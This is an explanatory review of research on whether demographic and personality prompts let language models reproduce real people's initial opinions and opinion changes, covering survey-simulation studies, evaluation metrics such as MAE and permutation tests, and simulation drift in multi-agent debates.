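# Demographic and personality prompts in language models: do they reproduce people's initial beliefs?

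## What persona prompts are and how their realism is measured

A large language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. If the prompt, which is the text sent to the model, describes a person and asks a question, the model can answer as that person might. Researchers call this persona conditioning. The description, called a persona or profile, usually lists demographic facts such as age, sex and education, and some studies add the person's scores on a personality test.

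The model's answer to a persona prompt looks like an opinion, and many studies treat it as the described person's initial belief, meaning the opinion that person holds on a topic before seeing any new argument or message. Researchers can test this with surveys that record both people's characteristics and their opinions. They describe a real respondent to the model, withhold that respondent's answer, and compare it with the model's.

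An invented prompt of the ordinary kind looks like this:

> You are a 46-year-old woman living in Leeds, England. You left school at 18 and work part-time in a pharmacy. On a personality test that runs from 1 (low) to 5 (high), you scored 3.5 for openness, 4.5 for conscientiousness, 2 for extraversion, 4 for agreeableness and 3 for neuroticism. How far do you agree that everyone should receive a universal basic income? Answer as this person would, with one number from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

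The five personality scores are the Big Five, the traits that psychologists most often use to describe personality. They are openness (curiosity and interest in ideas and art), conscientiousness (order and persistence), extraversion (sociability), agreeableness (warmth and cooperation) and neuroticism (a tendency to worry and low mood). People get their scores from a test in which they rate statements about themselves. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026), a study with 391 British participants, used a ten-item version of the test. *Natural Language Processing Psychometrics* (2026) used coarser personas, which set each trait at high, medium or low.

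The wording around these facts varies a lot. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues, 2026) uses a template that gives eight facts about a respondent, from sex to ethnicity, and ends with an instruction to select exactly one option. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (Kumagae and Kaneko, 2026) rotates between a mock interview, a description addressed to "you" and a description in the first person.

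The numbers at the end of the invented prompt form a five-point agreement scale: −2 for strongly disagree, −1 for disagree, 0 for neutral, 1 for agree and 2 for strongly agree. The middle is harder to interpret than the ends. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (Huang and Lee, 2026), 26% of 340 Americans surveyed neither agreed nor disagreed that vaccines are safe. Some may have had a middling view, and others may have had no view at all. Earlier survey research that Huang and Lee cite found that most people who picked this option had no opinion on the issue.

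### Reading off the answer

The simplest way to get a persona's answer is to take the one option the model names. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, also tried prompting the model to write a probability for every option. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) uses the model's internal probabilities instead of its written answer. A language model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text before it writes anything, so a researcher can look up the probabilities of the permitted answers and average them over many personas to simulate a population.

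Whether a model gives a single answer or a probability for each option affects the results. Suppose it puts 60% on "agree" and 40% on "disagree" for a certain profile. A researcher who keeps only the most likely option will record 100 simulated people with that profile as all agreeing, although the probabilities imply that about 40 would disagree. Chen and colleagues saw a large effect on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. They measured the gap between simulated and real answers on an index from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (the worst match). Their four models scored between 0.056 and 0.090 with single answers, and between 0.011 and 0.023 when they wrote out probabilities.

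### Who uses simulated people, and why the starting opinion matters

Survey researchers use personas to build silicon samples, sets of model-generated survey answers meant to stand in for a human sample. Political campaigns have also taken an interest. *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026) reported on focus groups of simulated voters as the American midterm elections approached. In market research, *Can AI predict what customers will buy?* (Popular AI, 2026) described a study by PyMC Labs and Colgate-Palmolive that compared simulated shoppers with 9,300 human respondents in 57 surveys about personal-care products. The study reported about 90% of human survey reliability, but that figure concerns what people said they would buy, and nobody checked it against actual purchases.

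In all these uses the initial belief is the end product, whereas in simulated online debates everything that follows depends on it. A typical simulation gives each artificial participant, or agent, an opinion on some topic, then has the agents exchange messages and revise their opinions over several rounds. An error in the initial opinion persists even if the model simulates the revisions perfectly. Suppose a real woman starts at 2, reads three hostile comments and drops to 1. If her simulated counterpart starts at 0 by mistake and also drops by one point, it ends at −1. The change is correct, but the agent's post-stance, its opinion after reading, is on the wrong side of the argument, and the agent will base its next messages on that opinion.

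Pohl and colleagues call the gradual departure from human-like beliefs over many rounds "simulation drift". They note that such simulations commonly start agents with random beliefs, which are not human-like even in the first round.

### Four tests of realism

A simulation can be realistic in four ways. It can match individuals, giving the same answer each person gave. It can match the answer distribution, which is the share of people choosing each option. It can match the differences between groups, such as the gap between young and old. It can also match the correlations between opinions. Someone's view on one issue often helps predict their view on another, and a correlation measures the strength of that link from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no link.

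The table uses ten invented people to show how these measures can give different results. It lists their own answers on universal basic income, then the answers from two simulations.

| Person | Age | Real answer | Age-only simulation | Wrong-people simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | under 40 | agree | agree | disagree |
| Ben | under 40 | agree | agree | disagree |
| Cara | under 40 | agree | agree | agree |
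| Dev | under 40 | disagree | agree | agree |
| Ella | under 40 | disagree | agree | agree |
| Frank | 40 or over | agree | disagree | disagree |
| Gita | 40 or over | agree | disagree | disagree |
| Hugh | 40 or over | disagree | disagree | agree |
| Iris | 40 or over | disagree | disagree | agree |
| Jon | 40 or over | disagree | disagree | disagree |

Five of the ten people agree in every column, so both simulations match the overall answer distribution, and a pollster who only wants that figure could use either. The age-only simulation gets six individuals right, but it has all five younger people agreeing and none of the older ones, when three younger and two older people actually agree. A campaign that used it to decide whom to target would see a generational divide that hardly exists. The wrong-people simulation gets the age groups exactly right but only two individuals, fewer than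 the five that random guessing would get on average, so it would be useless for giving Ann her starting opinion in a debate.

The age-only simulation is an extreme case of over-determination, in which the model treats a group label as more predictive of opinion than it is among real people. The opposite fault is flattening, in which the model makes group differences smaller than they really are. In the Pew Research Center report *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, Smith (2026) found that simulated respondents tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to give some answers almost unanimously.

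Measuring correlation requires a second question. Suppose the five people who actually agree with a basic income are also the five who want higher taxes on the wealthy, which gives a correlation of 1. A simulation could get every basic-income answer right and still assign the pro-tax answers to Cara, Dev, Ella, Hugh and Iris. Half the simulated population would still want the taxes, three younger people and two older ones, as in reality. But Cara would be the only supporter of a basic income who also wanted the taxes, and the correlation would drop to −0.6.

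Kumagae and Kaneko built a generator that drew each answer to World Values Survey questions separately from the real distribution, deliberately ignoring everything else the same "respondent" had said. Its answers to each question were indistinguishable from the human data, but its respondents were clearly unrealistic as whole people. Real respondents had a close match among them less often than in another human sample. Even a correlation score can miss this problem if it compares patterns across demographic groups and ignores how answers combine within a person. On one published score of that type, the generator reached 0.994, while two random halves of the real data reached 0.995 when compared with each other.

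*The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) uses a more direct check, the difference between the correlation of two psychological scales in the simulated sample and their correlation in the human sample. If the simulated correlation is 0.4 and the human one is 0.65, the error is 0.25. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) found this kind of failure when simulating respondents in Singapore. Population averages were moderately accurate, but the overall structure of opinion bore little resemblance to the human one.

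The other tests also disagree in real data. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, simulated respondents from 30 European countries. Adding the country's name to a short profile raised the typical correlation between simulated and real country averages from −0.03 to 0.52, but the match with individuals stayed negligible. When Huang and Lee rewrote a prompt in a more formal style, Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers agreed better with individuals' confidence in federal oversight of vaccine safety, but the distribution of its answers moved further from the real one. The shift was small and the other two models did not show it, so the result is best taken as proof only that the two tests can move in opposite directions.

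A simulation that matched every person's answer to every question would pass all four tests. No simulation comes close to that, and for an imperfect one, passing one test does not guarantee passing any other.

### Mean absolute error and the need for a baseline

Counting exact hits is harsh on a five-point scale, since "agree" is a much better guess than "strongly disagree" for someone who strongly agrees. Researchers therefore also report the mean absolute error, or MAE, the average gap in scale points between the simulated answer and the real one:

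MAE = (|s₁ − r₁| + |s₂ − r₂| + … + |sₙ − rₙ|) / n

Here s is the simulated answer, r the real answer and n the number of people. If three people really answer 2, 0 and −1 and the model gives 1, 0 and 1, the gaps are 1, 0 and 2, and the MAE is 1. The vertical bars drop the minus signs. Without them, the errors would be −1, 0 and 2, which average to only a third of a point because misses in opposite directions partly cancel. The MAE therefore doesn't show whether a model leans in one direction, so Pohl and colleagues also report a separate test for that.

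An MAE of 1 means very little without a baseline. A predictor that answers 0 for everybody can never miss by more than two points. If real opinions are spread evenly over the five options, its MAE is 1.2, and random guessing would average 1.6. Giving credit for near misses also raises the scores of uninformed guesses. On the 0-to-1 score of Taday Morocho and colleagues, random guessing earned 0.537, although it hit the exact answer only 27% of the time.

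A result needs a baseline, a simple predictor that the model must beat before anyone can say it adds information. Chen and colleagues used several. The simplest gives everyone the most common answer to the question. Another gives each person the most common answer among real people with the same demographics. A third, logistic regression, is a standard statistical method that learns how much weight to give each fact about a person. They fitted all of these on half of the respondents and tested them on the other half, so no baseline was tested on answers used to fit it. In the ten-person table, a lookup by age would answer "agree" for everyone under 40 and "disagree" for everyone else, just as the age-only simulation does. A language model that got six of those ten people right would do no better than this lookup.

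Comparing a language model with a simpler baseline can change how accurate it looks. On the five-point vaccine-safety question, Huang and Lee measured a mean absolute error (MAE) of 0.97 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is less than one step on the scale. A conventional statistical model given the same six facts about each person had a lower MAE of 0.70.

Fitted baselines have an advantage over language models because they have learned from real answers to the question being tested, and people often turn to a language model because they have no such answers. Kumagae and Kaneko therefore treat their fitted baselines as reference points rather than direct competitors. Still, if a model does worse than a tally of real answers where those exist, there is little reason to trust it where they don't.

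### Demographic facts, personality and attitudes

A demographic fact, such as age, sex, education or region, describes a person's position in society. A personality trait is a general habit of feeling or behaviour and does not include a position on any issue. An attitude is a judgement for or against something, such as support for a basic income. Party identification and ideology are also attitudes, because a person who calls herself a conservative has already told the researcher a good deal about her views.

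Prompts that researchers call demographic often contain attitudes. Huang and Lee's six "sociodemographic" variables include party identification. Chen and colleagues' American profiles include both party and political views, and Wang counts left-right orientation and party affiliation among 20 demographic variables. Kumagae and Kaneko acknowledge in a footnote that party and ideology are political, but call them demographic for brevity. By contrast, the prompt in *Necessary for What?* (2026) puts personal facts in one block and the respondent's earlier survey answers in another.

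The label matters because attitudes can carry more information than age or sex. In the vaccine data, 70% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans had a great deal of confidence in federal oversight, so including party in a persona gives the model much of the answer. If the model then does well, it has shown that it can use a political opinion to predict the answer to a related question. That is useful, but it is different from inferring opinions from age, sex and schooling. In the extreme case, the profile contains the answer itself. Wang dropped seven of the 27 initial variables because they overlapped with the survey questions the model had to answer.

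Some facts are hard to classify as either demographics or beliefs. Taday Morocho and colleagues include religious denomination in the profile, as most surveys would, but two of their 31 questions are about how often a person attends services and what religion is for.

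## A direct test with 391 British participants

Pohl and colleagues had six language models predict the initial beliefs of real people and compared the predictions with what those people had said. The prompts included each person's demographics, Big Five scores and familiarity with the topic. None of the models produced a realistic set of opinions, and all of them placed too few people at the extremes. The models then updated these predicted opinions based on some online comments, and all six got the updated opinions wrong as well. When the prompt included each person's true initial stance, the updated opinions from five of the six models no longer showed a detectable bias in either direction.

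The researchers recruited 430 people in the United Kingdom through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and 391 of them completed all three topics on time. The topics were universal basic income, penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs. Some participants saw a statement in favour and others saw one against. They gave their opinion, read three Reddit comments, gave their opinion again and ranked the comments by how convincing they were. Each topic had nine comments, divided into three fixed sets, and each participant read one set.

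Each participant had one simulated counterpart per model, which read the same three comments as the participant. Across three topics, this gave 1,173 pairs of human and simulated answers per model. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and two that anyone can download, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

The demographic facts included age, gender, ethnicity, country of birth, employment and highest qualification. None of these is an attitude, so this is a purer test of demographic prompting than the American studies that put party or ideology in the profile. It is also a harder test, because someone's opinion of penalty shootouts would be hard to predict from their schooling or conscientiousness.

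### The initial stances the models invented

Pohl and colleagues compared the simulated and real initial stances with a chi-squared test. This test uses the number of people in each group who chose each answer to calculate the probability of a gap that large if the groups did not really differ. For all six models, the probability was below 0.0001. The simulated populations had too few people who strongly agreed or strongly disagreed.

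A model could have avoided this without any information about individuals, because it can match the proportion of people who chose each of the five options even when age and personality barely predict an opinion.

With over a thousand answers, even a modest gap gives a tiny p-value, so the p-value of 0.0001 shows that the distributions differ but very little about how much. It also doesn't show how well the agents reproduce individual people's beliefs. Some of the shortage of extreme answers may come from taking only one answer per agent, which also worsened the match in Chen, Zhu and Zheng's study.

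The models then read the comments and updated the initial stances they had generated. The updated stances differed from the human ones for every model, again with p below 0.0001. Much of this difference follows from the earlier one, since an error in the initial stance would persist even if the model updated perfectly. A persona alone therefore gives the wrong opinions after a discussion as well as before it, but this isn't evidence that the models became worse at updating.

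### What the permutation test can detect

Pohl and colleagues used a paired permutation test to judge post-stances. The test subtracts the human's post-stance from the simulated one in each pair, then averages the differences over all pairs. If the model has no lean in either direction, a difference of +1 is as likely as a difference of −1, and it should not matter which answer in a pair is labelled "human". So a computer randomly swaps the labels in some of the pairs, which flips the sign of those differences, and recalculates the average, repeating this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which the average is at least as far from zero as the real one.

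The test averages signed differences, so errors in opposite directions cancel. If four people have true post-stances of 2, 2, −2 and −2, and a model answers 0 for all of them, the differences are −2, −2, 2 and 2, which average to zero. The model gets the best possible result on the test even though it is wrong by two points for every person.

That example matters because Pohl and colleagues found the same pull towards neutral in all six models. Their main test can't detect this fault in a population with about as many strong supporters as strong opponents. It does detect a lean, such as when a model makes everybody half a point too favourable to weight-loss drugs.

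### Updates from the true initial stance

Once the models received each participant's real initial stance, only Llama 3.3 70B still showed a significant lean. Its post-stances were off by 0.118 of a point on average (p = 0.001). The average difference was 0.055 for Qwen3-32B (p = 0.081) and 0.011 for GPT-5 mini (p = 0.753). Because they ran several tests, Pohl and colleagues counted a difference as significant only if its p-value was below about 0.0083.

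A non-significant difference is not evidence that two things are equal, so these results do not establish that five models succeeded and only Llama failed. A rough calculation from the published figures gives a plausible range for Qwen3-32B's lean of about −0.01 to 0.12, so it may be as large as Llama's. For GPT-5 mini the range is about −0.06 to 0.08. This range is more useful than the p-value alone because it shows that any lean is probably less than a tenth of a point, which would hardly matter in most applications. An equivalence test would set the largest tolerable lean in advance and then check whether the whole range falls within that limit.

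The models also revised their stances more often than the participants did, but by smaller amounts, a difference the averages don't show. Pohl and colleagues did not test why, but they suspect that models trained to follow instructions tend to act whenever a prompt mentions that they may. They point to a similar result in an advice-taking experiment by Rieger and Roesler, where simulated participants rarely stuck to their first estimate.

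An invented example with ten people shows how such a difference can affect the scores. After reading the comments, two people drop by two points and the other eight don't move, so the average change is −0.4. A model predicts that four people drop by one point each, which also averages −0.4, so the permutation test shows no difference. The model's MAE is 0.4 if those four include the two who really moved, and 0.8 if they include neither.

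A predictor that assumes nobody changes their mind would have an MAE of 0.4 on the same ten people. This is the obvious baseline for any study of opinion change because it requires only the initial stance. Its MAE equals the average distance people moved, in either direction. The model in the example matches this baseline only because it identifies both people who moved.

In further runs on newer downloadable models, the lowest MAE was 0.69 in the Gemma 4 family and 0.78 in the Qwen3.5 family. A score of 0.69 beats the no-change baseline only if participants moved by more than 0.69 of a point on average. On basic income, support fell by 0.43 of a point in one group and 0.36 in the other. The average movement can't be smaller than the net movement, so the baseline's MAE on that topic is at least about 0.4. It could be well above that, since some people may have moved up while others moved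 down. An MAE of 0.69 alone therefore doesn't show that the model predicted anyone's change of mind. Most of its accuracy could come from the initial stance that the researchers put in the prompt.

Splitting the results by the wording people saw reveals errors that partly cancel in the total. People who saw the statement in favour of a basic income started at 0.39 on average, and those who saw the opposing statement started at 0.61. Both groups then dropped by similar amounts. Gemini 3 Flash's simulated participants dropped by 0.54 in the first group, slightly more than the real people, but by only 0.05 in the second, which was much less. Claude Opus 4.6 showed the same pattern, with drops of 0.50 and 0.13.

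Wording also affected the human participants, but at an earlier stage. Those who saw the favourable statement about penalty shootouts or weight-loss drugs reported more support before reading any comments. Anyone who takes initial stances from an existing survey would benefit from checking how it worded the question.

### Which comments convince

Participants and models both ranked the three comments they had read. Pohl and colleagues compared the rankings with Kendall's correlation, which looks at every pair of comments and asks whether the human and the model put them in the same order:

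τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Three comments make three pairs. If a person ranks them A, B, C and the model ranks them B, A, C, they agree on two pairs and disagree on one, so τ is 1/3. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1. The six models' average τ ranged from −0.036 for Llama 3.3 70B to 0.020 for Claude Opus 4.6, so a model's ranking did not help predict how the matching person had ranked the comments.

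Another human might not have predicted a given person's ranking much better than the models did, because the participants disagreed so much that most comments ended up with similar average ranks. The more telling result is that each model tended to rate the same comments as convincing whichever persona it had, so its answers did not vary the way the participants' did.

A larger study of persuasion had similar results. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, used a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and publicly mark the replies that changed their view. They assembled 3,016 pairs of replies, each with one that had persuaded the poster and one that had not, and asked eight models to play the poster and judge each reply. Instead of a demographic profile, the models had the poster's own statement of the opinion and the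 reasons for it, which is more relevant.

The models' judgments were wrong between 41% and 46% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Their scores on Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, ranged from 0.079 to 0.178.

The totals were similar, but Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted about three quarters of the replies that had failed to persuade the real poster, while GLM-4.7 rejected about three fifths of those that had succeeded. The models still agreed with one another considerably more than any of them agreed with the humans, partly because people and models responded to different features of the replies. Longer replies and replies with links did better with both, but people were more likely to be persuaded by replies that brought in new material, while the models favoured replies that stuck closely to the words of the original post.

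### Leaving out parts of the persona

To test how much the persona contributed, Pohl and colleagues also removed the demographic facts, the personality scores or both, and reran three of the models. The table gives the average difference between simulated and human post-stances, with the p-value in brackets.

| Persona in the prompt | Qwen3-32B | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.055 (0.081) | 0.118 (0.001) | 0.011 (0.753) |
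| No demographics | 0.083 (0.008) | 0.112 (0.001) | −0.003 (0.959) |
| No personality | 0.060 (0.061) | 0.117 (0.001) | 0.055 (0.104) |
| Neither | 0.073 (0.023) | 0.129 (below 0.001) | −0.005 (0.898) |

Llama's lean hardly changes when persona details are removed, and GPT-5 mini comes slightly closer to the human average with no persona. Qwen3-32B's result becomes significant without the demographics, but only narrowly (p = 0.008 against a threshold of 0.0083), and is no longer significant when the personality scores are removed too. These differences look like small random variation. Pohl and colleagues conclude that the persona had no consistent effect on how faithful the simulation was.

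That conclusion is narrow because every version of the prompt, including the emptiest, contained the person's true initial stance and topic familiarity. Someone's age may well add nothing to a prediction of their second answer when the model already has their first, but it could still help predict the first. Testing this would require asking the models for initial stances with and without the persona and checking which set is closer to the real answers, a comparison the table doesn't include.

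The test also limits what the result can show, because it compares average differences. A persona is supposed to help a model tell people apart. If removing it made the errors for individuals larger but left them balanced between too high and too low, the figures in the table would stay the same.

A separate analysis gives stronger reason to doubt that personas help models reproduce how people *update* their beliefs. Pohl and colleagues looked for characteristics associated with a change of opinion, among the humans and in each model. For the humans, initial stance, topic, topic familiarity, and working part-time or full-time stood out. Initial stance is bound to matter, since someone who already strongly agrees can only keep that view or agree less. No personality trait stood out. If traits don't affect how far real people move, including them in a prompt won't help a model reproduce that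 movement.

Some models responded to characteristics that made no visible difference among people. Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3-32B changed their answers according to the persona's agreeableness, and GPT-5.2 according to ethnicity and highest qualification. This resembles over-determination, where a label affects opinion change in the model but the real characteristic does not affect it in people. But the analysis covered more than a hundred coefficients, and roughly one in twenty would pass its cut-off by chance, so each of these results is weak evidence on its own. The link with part-time work may also be a chance result.

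### Larger and newer models

Pohl and colleagues also ran the true-stance version of their experiment on models of various sizes from two more families, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4. Individual errors were generally smaller in models with more parameters, the internal values that a model learns in training. In each family, the largest model that uses all its parameters at once had the lowest MAE. The trend had exceptions, such as the Qwen3.5 model with 2 billion parameters, which was less accurate than the one with 0.8 billion.

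Lean had no consistent relation to model size. The 0.8-billion-parameter model showed no significant lean, whereas the 122-billion-parameter model did. It would be odd to conclude that the smaller model is the better simulator, so this result is perhaps the study's clearest sign that passing the permutation test is only weak evidence that a model simulates people well.

The researchers also considered whether the pull towards neutral comes from post-training, the later stage of training in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and give answers that people like. They compared versions of OLMo 3 saved at different points during post-training and found that accuracy did not steadily rise or fall. This is evidence against post-training as a general cause of poor simulation, but overall accuracy might not reveal a change in how often a model picks the middle answer.

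Stronger models than the six in the main experiment have appeared since. MAE fell as model size increased, which gives some reason to expect smaller individual errors from them. There is little evidence so far that newer models are better at judging persuasion. GPT-5.5, which is newer than GPT-5.2, came first among the eight models in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, with the score of 0.178. Neither finding establishes how well a newer model would guess initial stances from a persona. That depends on whether the persona contains the necessary information, since a model can't be trained to extract information that isn't there.

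### A second study with 341 participants

Two months before Pohl and colleagues, Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026) published a similar comparison, *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, and also found unrealistic initial beliefs. They gave 12 downloadable models the demographics and Big Five scores of 341 people from an earlier experiment. Each person had rated three statements about immigration or about oil and fuel, some true and some false, from 0 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree), for a total of 1,023 ratings.

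The table shows the human ratings beside those of six of the models. The last column gives the Wasserstein distance, which is the average number of scale points the simulated answers would have to move to match the distribution of the human ones. The standard deviation measures how widely the answers spread around their average.

| Source of ratings | Average | Standard deviation | Distance from human distribution |
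|---|---|---|---|
| Human participants | 2.25 | 1.25 | 0.06 (between two random halves) |
| Llama 3 70B | 2.21 | 1.22 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.57 | 1.01 | 0.47 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 3.10 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3 32B | 1.80 | 1.48 | 0.47 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.20 | 1.46 | 1.06 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.86 | 1.37 | 1.40 |

Proma and colleagues found a statistically significant difference from the human ratings for ten of the 12 models. Llama 3 70B, one of the two exceptions, shows again that the lack of a significant difference does not mean a model matches people. Its ratings have almost the same average and spread as the human ratings, but their distribution is over four times as far from the human one as two random halves of the human sample are from each other. The significance test used here mainly detects whether one set of answers is higher than the other, so it misses errors that balance out.

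Agreement with individuals was modest. The best model, Llama 3.3 70B, reached a correlation of 0.31 between its ratings and those of the people it simulated. Part of that correlation may not come from the personas. If people tend to accept some statements and reject others, a model that rates the commonly believed statements higher will get a positive correlation even if it gives the same ratings for every persona.

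The two studies seem to conflict on how often models give extreme answers. Pohl and colleagues found too few extreme answers in every model. In the study by Proma and colleagues, all six models that write out their reasoning before answering gave "strongly disagree" more often than any other rating. Both studies tested Qwen3-32B. It avoided the extremes on basic income, shootouts and weight-loss drugs, but its answers on immigration and fuel were more spread out than the human ones.

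The most likely explanation is that the studies used different kinds of statements. Two thirds of those in Proma and colleagues' data were false, and they suggest that reasoning models may be better at recognising this. A model that rejects a claim because it has worked out that the claim is false is no longer answering as the person in the prompt. Questions about basic income have no correct answer, so the same model can take a moderate position on them. If this is right, a simulated population will be too moderate on matters of opinion and too well informed on matters of fact, and a correction that works for one kind of question will make the other worse. The studies also differed in their settings and participants, so only a direct comparison on both kinds of statement would show whether this explanation is right.

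After giving their ratings, the participants saw what several others had answered and could revise their own. Proma and colleagues measured conformity as the correlation between how far the others' average lay from a person's first rating and how far that person then moved. The correlation was about 0.32 for the humans. Eleven of the 12 models scored higher, eight of them significantly so, with a maximum of 0.55. The models in this experiment revised their own first ratings, which may inflate the correlation a little, because an unusually high or low first answer makes a move back towards the middle more likely even without influence from others.

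### Random starts and simulation drift

Both studies tested a single revision, but online debates involve many, which raises the problem that Pohl and colleagues call simulation drift. Their most favourable results depended on giving each model the person's true stance just before it read the comments. A simulation can do this only once. In the second round, the agent starts from the stance it produced in the first, and no human answer can replace it because the real person never had that second conversation. If invented stances lead to wrong updates, later rounds start from increasingly doubtful positions.

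Even a slight bias can add up. Suppose an agent starts at 2 and moves 10% closer to neutral each round, while the person it represents stays at 2. After one round the agent is at 1.8, a difference few tests would detect. After ten rounds it is at 0.7. Pohl and colleagues did not run a second round, so they infer drift from their results but have not measured it.

Many simulations don't start from real opinions. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding Echo Chambers*, set up 50 agents who exchanged views for 30 simulated days. They gave the agents random ages and sexes, set each Big Five trait with a 50% chance, and spread the initial beliefs evenly between −2 and 2. *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026) assigns each agent one of five preset opinions.

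Wang and colleagues wanted to compare their agents with older mathematical models of opinion and to see whether the shape of a social network can produce echo chambers. An even spread of opinions is useful for this because every run starts alike, but it is a problem if someone takes the outcome as a forecast for a real population. In their simulation, an agent only hears from neighbours whose opinions are within two points of its own. With an even spread, an agent at 2 can hear from at least half of its neighbours on average. If 80% of the population opposed the idea, it could hear from no more than 20% on average. A wrong starting distribution therefore changes what agents read as well as their starting opinions. Researchers could instead start from surveyed opinions, using a related opinion if nobody has asked the exact question.

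Agents that start with accurate opinions may not keep them. *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents* (Chuang, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) showed this using questions with a known answer, such as whether global warming is a hoax. Ten agents received detailed personas, including a political leaning and an initial belief. At each of 100 steps, one agent wrote a short post, and another read it and reported its belief. The agents ran on GPT-3.5, and a separate model converted their reports into numbers from −2 to 2.

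In one run, all ten agents began as firm believers that global warming is a hoax, at 2 on the scale. No agent could have learned the opposite view from another, yet the group ended at −1.3, rejecting the hoax theory. When the researchers reversed the statement and started all ten agents at −2 on the claim that global warming is real, the agents shifted only to −1.2, so they were still deniers, but less extreme ones. The agents thus moved further towards the accepted view when they had a false claim to reject than when they had a true one to endorse. The same asymmetry appeared across 15 topics when the initial beliefs were evenly spread. Average belief in false claims fell to −1.33, while average belief in true ones rose only to 0.52.

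Social influence can't explain the first run. In the standard mathematical account, the Friedkin–Johnsen model, a person's next opinion is a weighted average of their original opinion and the current opinions of the people around them:

xᵢ(t + 1) = aᵢ · xᵢ(0) + (1 − aᵢ) · (weighted average of others' opinions at time t)

Here xᵢ(0) is person i's initial opinion, and aᵢ, a number between 0 and 1, is how strongly they hold to it. An average cannot fall outside the range of the numbers that go into it, so if everyone starts at 2, everyone stays at 2. The agents' shift from 2 to −1.3 must therefore come from the language model. Chuang and colleagues confirmed this by repeatedly asking agents for their opinion without letting them talk to anyone, and found that their answers still tended to move towards the truth.

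They found similar trends with GPT-4, which was then the newer model. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) reports a related effect. In some model families, the agents' opinions stay within the range they started from, as the equation requires. In others, something other than the initial opinion influences the agents, and their views on the correct answer move outside that range.

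Chuang and colleagues made the agents more stubborn by telling them to dismiss anything that contradicted their beliefs, and opinions then stayed far apart. But because the instruction itself sets the amount of disagreement, researchers can't use such a simulation to estimate how much disagreement would survive a real debate.

*DEBATE* (Chuang, Tu and colleagues, 2025), a later project by some of the same researchers, comes closest to measuring drift against real conversations. The team recruited Americans for discussions in groups of four and kept the data of 2,788 people in 697 groups, on 107 topics. Each participant gave a private opinion, talked to the other three members one at a time, and gave a private opinion again. In the simulated version, each agent received everything Pohl and colleagues recommend and more: the participant's demographics, true initial opinion, written reasons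 for it, and first public post.

Within three rounds of conversation, the simulated groups nevertheless moved much closer to agreement than the human groups did. When the researchers trained three smaller models further on the human conversations, the simulated groups converged less strongly, even on topics left out of the training. Their individual members still changed their opinions differently from the human participants.

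## How well demographics and personality predict attitudes in real people

Two women can match on every demographic and personality trait in a persona and still disagree about a basic income. A simulator that sees only the persona and gives both the same answer must be wrong about at least one of them. How often people with the same persona disagree doesn't depend on the model, so researchers can measure it with ordinary survey data.

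The usual measure of how well people's characteristics predict their opinions is R², the share of variance explained. Variance is the square of the standard deviation and measures how widely opinions spread around their average. R² ranges from 0, when knowing someone's characteristics doesn't improve a guess about their opinion, to 1, when the characteristics determine it exactly. With a single predictor, R² is the correlation squared, so a correlation of 0.2 explains 4% of the variance and a correlation of 0.1 explains 1%.

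### Demographic facts

In *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, Hu and Collier (2024) calculated R² for ten sets of judgments about short texts and for one election survey. The text datasets contain people's ratings of things like the toxicity of a tweet or the politeness of an email, along with some information about each rater. Ratings differ partly because the texts themselves differ, so Hu and Collier let each text have its own typical rating and measured how much the raters' characteristics explained beyond that. The table shows six of the ten text datasets and the election survey.

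| What people judged or chose | Facts about each person | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptability of an action (volunteers in 87 countries) | Demographics | 0.005 |
| Politeness of emails | Demographics | 0.014 |
| Offensiveness of Reddit comments | Demographics | 0.029 |
| Irony in online replies | Demographics | 0.091 |
| Acceptability of behaviour described on Reddit | Demographics | 0.097 |
| Toxicity of online comments | Demographics, attitudes, online habits | 0.106 |
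| Presidential vote in 2012 | Demographics, attitudes, behaviour | 0.719 |

Differences between the texts explained much more of the variance in ratings than differences between the raters did, about 70% in one dataset. But across the ten datasets, roughly 25% to 70% of the variance was explained by neither the text nor any recorded fact about the rater.

Individual facts about a person added very little predictive power. In the large toxicity dataset, removing age from the regression lowered R² by 0.4 percentage points, removing education lowered it by 0.9, and removing political affiliation lowered it by 1.8. These figures slightly understate how much each fact predicts, because the remaining facts can carry some of the same information. Someone's religiosity, for example, gives some indication of their politics.

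These percentages don't apply directly to initial beliefs, because finding a tweet offensive is different from having a position on a basic income. The election survey is a closer comparison.

### Partisan questions

The 2012 vote data came from the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey of voters. The R² of 0.719 is far higher than in the other datasets, but much of that comes from using one political fact to predict another, because the profile included political attitudes and behaviour.

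Hu and Collier also took 21 other questions from the same survey and calculated how well the profile predicted the answers of 600 respondents.

| Question | R² |
|---|---|
| Approval of the president's handling of the economy | 0.66 |
| Blame of the president for poor economic conditions | 0.61 |
| Approval of the president's handling of foreign relations | 0.58 |
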